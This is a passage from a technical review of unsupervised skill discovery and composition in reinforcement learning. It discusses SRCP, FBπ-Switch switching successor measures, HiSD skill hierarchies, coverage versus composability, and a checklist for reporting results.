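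Learning from images is still harder. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, report that forward-backward representations and HILP do well when the agent observes state variables but much worse when it sees only images. HILP uses the same form of reward as METRA but learns from a fixed dataset. To find the cause, the researchers compared versions of HILP on a task where a walker has to stand. With images, the estimated rewards still tracked the true returns, but the estimated values tracked them less closely. The basic features were therefore adequate, and the problem was mainly in the successor features.

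SRCP trains the image-processing network separately to predict the effects of actions. It also replaces the policy network with one that can represent several different ways of acting in the same state. On 16 image-based tasks, SRCP had the best zero-shot performance of the methods compared.

No method leads in all these uses. SD3 had the highest score after fine-tuning in Xiao and colleagues' 2025 comparison, METRA and CSF led the 2024 sequencing tests, and SRCP led the 2026 zero-shot tests with images. These comparisons used different tasks, and no method appeared in all three. In most zero-shot tests, the agent uses one task vector for the whole run, so a good score doesn't show that it can follow one skill with another.

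### Adding sequencing to zero-shot methods

Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to predict the result of a handoff from ordinary successor measures. Suppose the agent starts in state s, follows policy π_w until it first reaches state w, and then follows policy π. Write M(π, s, x) for the expected discounted time that π spends in state x after starting in s. The time that the two policies together spend in x is then

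M(π_w, s, x) + k [M(π, w, x) − M(π_w, w, x)]

where k = M(π_w, s, w) / M(π_w, w, w).

The first term describes an agent that follows π_w forever. The bracket replaces what π_w would have done after reaching w with what π does from there. The factor k is the average discount at the moment the agent first reaches w, counting runs that never reach it as zero.

For example, suppose reaching w from s always takes five steps, with no reward on the way, and the discount is 0.9. Then k is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. From w, continuing with π_w is worth 2 and switching to π is worth 10. From s, following π_w throughout is worth 1.2, and switching to π at w is worth 1.2 + 0.59 × (10 − 2) = 5.9. GPI's predictions leave out such switches, so GPI missed the better path in the two-state example.

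The formula is exact when the handoff happens in state w itself. A simulated ant with 29 state variables will almost never reach the same state twice, so the networks have to generalise from nearby states. Stojanovic and Proutiere also had trouble estimating the value of continuing with π_w after w, and left that term out in practice. In the example, the estimate for switching would rise from 5.9 to 7.1 without it.

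Their method, FBπ-Switch, learns a controller that picks subgoals with these estimates and a low-level policy that pursues them. The controller picks a subgoal at every step, so the low-level policy doesn't have to reach one before pursuing the next. The researchers trained it on fixed datasets and tested it in ant mazes from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals. Each result is an average over five goals and five random seeds. HIQL, an earlier method designed only for reaching goals, also uses a controller and a low-level policy.

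| Maze | HIQL | FBπ-Switch | FBπ-Switch without controller | Forward-backward without controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 93% | 87% | 70% | 47% |
| Large | 73% | 66% | 37% | 21% |
| Teleport | 42% | 40% | 29% | 25% |
| Giant | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The controller clearly helped FBπ-Switch in the first three mazes. It trained for an additional 500,000 steps while the low-level policy stayed frozen, so the improvement didn't come from better low-level behaviour. Because almost every run failed in the giant maze, the results there can't show which method sequences skills better.

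The researchers also swapped controllers and low-level policies between FBπ-Switch and a forward-backward agent with a controller. They report results for these swapped pairs as percentage changes, so the success rates calculated from them in this table are approximate.

| Low-level policy | Controller | Medium | Large | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | None | 47% | 21% | 25% |
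| Forward-backward | Forward-backward | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| Forward-backward | FBπ-Switch | 60% | 15% | 11% |
| FBπ-Switch | None | 70% | 37% | 29% |
| FBπ-Switch | Forward-backward | 65% | 38% | 23% |
| FBπ-Switch | FBπ-Switch | 87% | 66% | 40% |

Stojanovic and Proutiere conclude that the forward-backward controller found useful subgoals but that its low-level policy limited its performance. The low-level policy was a limit, since replacing it raised success in all three mazes. But the forward-backward controller did no better overall than using no controller, whichever low-level policy it used, so there is little reason to think that its subgoals helped.

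The FBπ-Switch controller improved success in all three mazes with its own low-level policy, but in only one with the other policy. It may need a policy that can carry out its choices. Or it may have learned to suit its own policy, which is why each controller should be trained from scratch for each skill set. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, because results varied by up to 12 points between seeds.

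The method also works for tasks with rewards in several places. FBπ-Switch had the best average return on these tasks in the large and giant mazes. The version without a controller also did well in the giant maze, probably because nearby rewards could guide it.

### Scoring a hierarchy by reuse

Another way to compare discovered skills is to check whether the same combinations of them recur. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* does this with HiSD, a method that divides recordings of successful runs into skills. HiSD then replaces each pair of skills that occurs together more than once with a new, larger skill. It repeats this process, so every run becomes a tree in which larger skills contain smaller ones.

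The main measure of reuse is the number of different trees in 500 runs. Fewer trees mean that HiSD broke similar runs down in the same way. The tests used Craftax, a two-dimensional game about gathering and crafting, and Minecraft. They compared HiSD with trees built from correctly labelled skills and with OMPN, an earlier method that needs more information about the runs.

| Runs | Correct labels | HiSD | OMPN |
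|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood and stone in any order | 9 | 9 | 499 |
| Make a stone pickaxe, fixed order | 1 | 36 | 500 |
| Make a stone pickaxe, varied order | 7 | 47 | 500 |
| Mixed crafting tasks | 5 | 13 | 391 |
| Minecraft, 14 types of skill | 151 | 500 | 500 |

A low count isn't enough by itself, because a method that labelled every moment of every run as the same skill would produce only one tree. The comparison with correct labels guards against this, but discovered skills often have no correct labels.

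The researchers also tested whether the trees helped an agent learn. They trained a policy for each skill to imitate the recordings, then trained a controller to choose when to use each skill. On the task of making a wooden pickaxe in Craftax, the agent with HiSD's larger skills nearly reached the maximum reward within about 30,000 steps. It did better than an agent with only the basic HiSD skills and almost as well as one with a hierarchy built from correct labels. An agent with primitive actions failed. The test included most of the reference sets needed for a fair comparison, but not random skills.

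In Minecraft, the agent with HiSD's larger skills collected a log in half of its runs, again more often than the agent with only the basic skills. Agents with correctly labelled skills always succeeded. HiSD had produced a different tree for each of the 500 Minecraft runs, so the count of distinct trees suggested no reuse. But that count compares whole runs, so it misses any useful parts shared by runs whose trees differ elsewhere. Counting how often each larger skill recurs would probably predict its usefulness better.

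These skills came from runs in which someone or something had already performed them in a workable order. Skills from reward-free exploration have no such record, and a combination that is common in random exploration may achieve nothing.

### Whether diversity or coverage predicts composition

Zheng and colleagues measured state coverage and performance under a controller, but they did not calculate how closely the two were related. CSF and METRA did well on both measures, which is some evidence that coverage helps. Six methods are too few to establish that, because a rank correlation across six methods has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The methods also differ in many ways besides coverage. On HalfCheetah, all six reached goals about equally well, so any differences in coverage mattered little there.

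The coverage score counts the different horizontal positions that the robot visits, whether or not another skill could start there. A better measure of whether skills compose would count only states from which at least one other skill succeeds.

Diversity and coverage don't always go together. Xiao and colleagues trained ten skills in a maze with each of several methods. The paths of DIAYN's and DADS's skills were easy to tell apart but never reached the far side. CIC's skills covered the whole maze, but their paths were tangled. Each skill was tested alone, so the results don't show which set would have been easier to sequence.

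The same researchers also varied how strongly their method, SD3, rewarded exploration. At low settings, each skill ended in a consistent place, but the agent didn't explore the whole maze. At the highest setting, it explored thoroughly, but the skills' endings were scattered, and a handoff between skills often depends on consistent endings.

A better experiment than comparing unrelated methods might be to train one method at several exploration settings, with many seeds for each, and run every resulting skill set with the same controllers. Coverage would then vary while the learning algorithm stayed the same. If success rose with coverage and then fell as the skills' end states became scattered, a simple correlation between coverage and success might be close to zero even though coverage mattered.

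### A reporting checklist

For a new discovery method, a report should give:

- the number of skills, how long each runs, and where each started during training
- the steps spent on discovery and on training each controller, and any reward samples used to identify a task
- whether the skills stayed frozen
- where each skill ends, how often it ends there, and the success rate of each handoff tested
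- results for every pairing of skill set and controller, with at least two kinds of controller
- results for random skills, primitive actions and hand-made skills under the same controllers
- success at each position in chains whose order was not part of training, and how often the controller used each skill
- for zero-shot combination, returns on held-out tasks beside the return of the best single skill
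- diversity, coverage and composition scores for every seed, so that others can check whether they are related.
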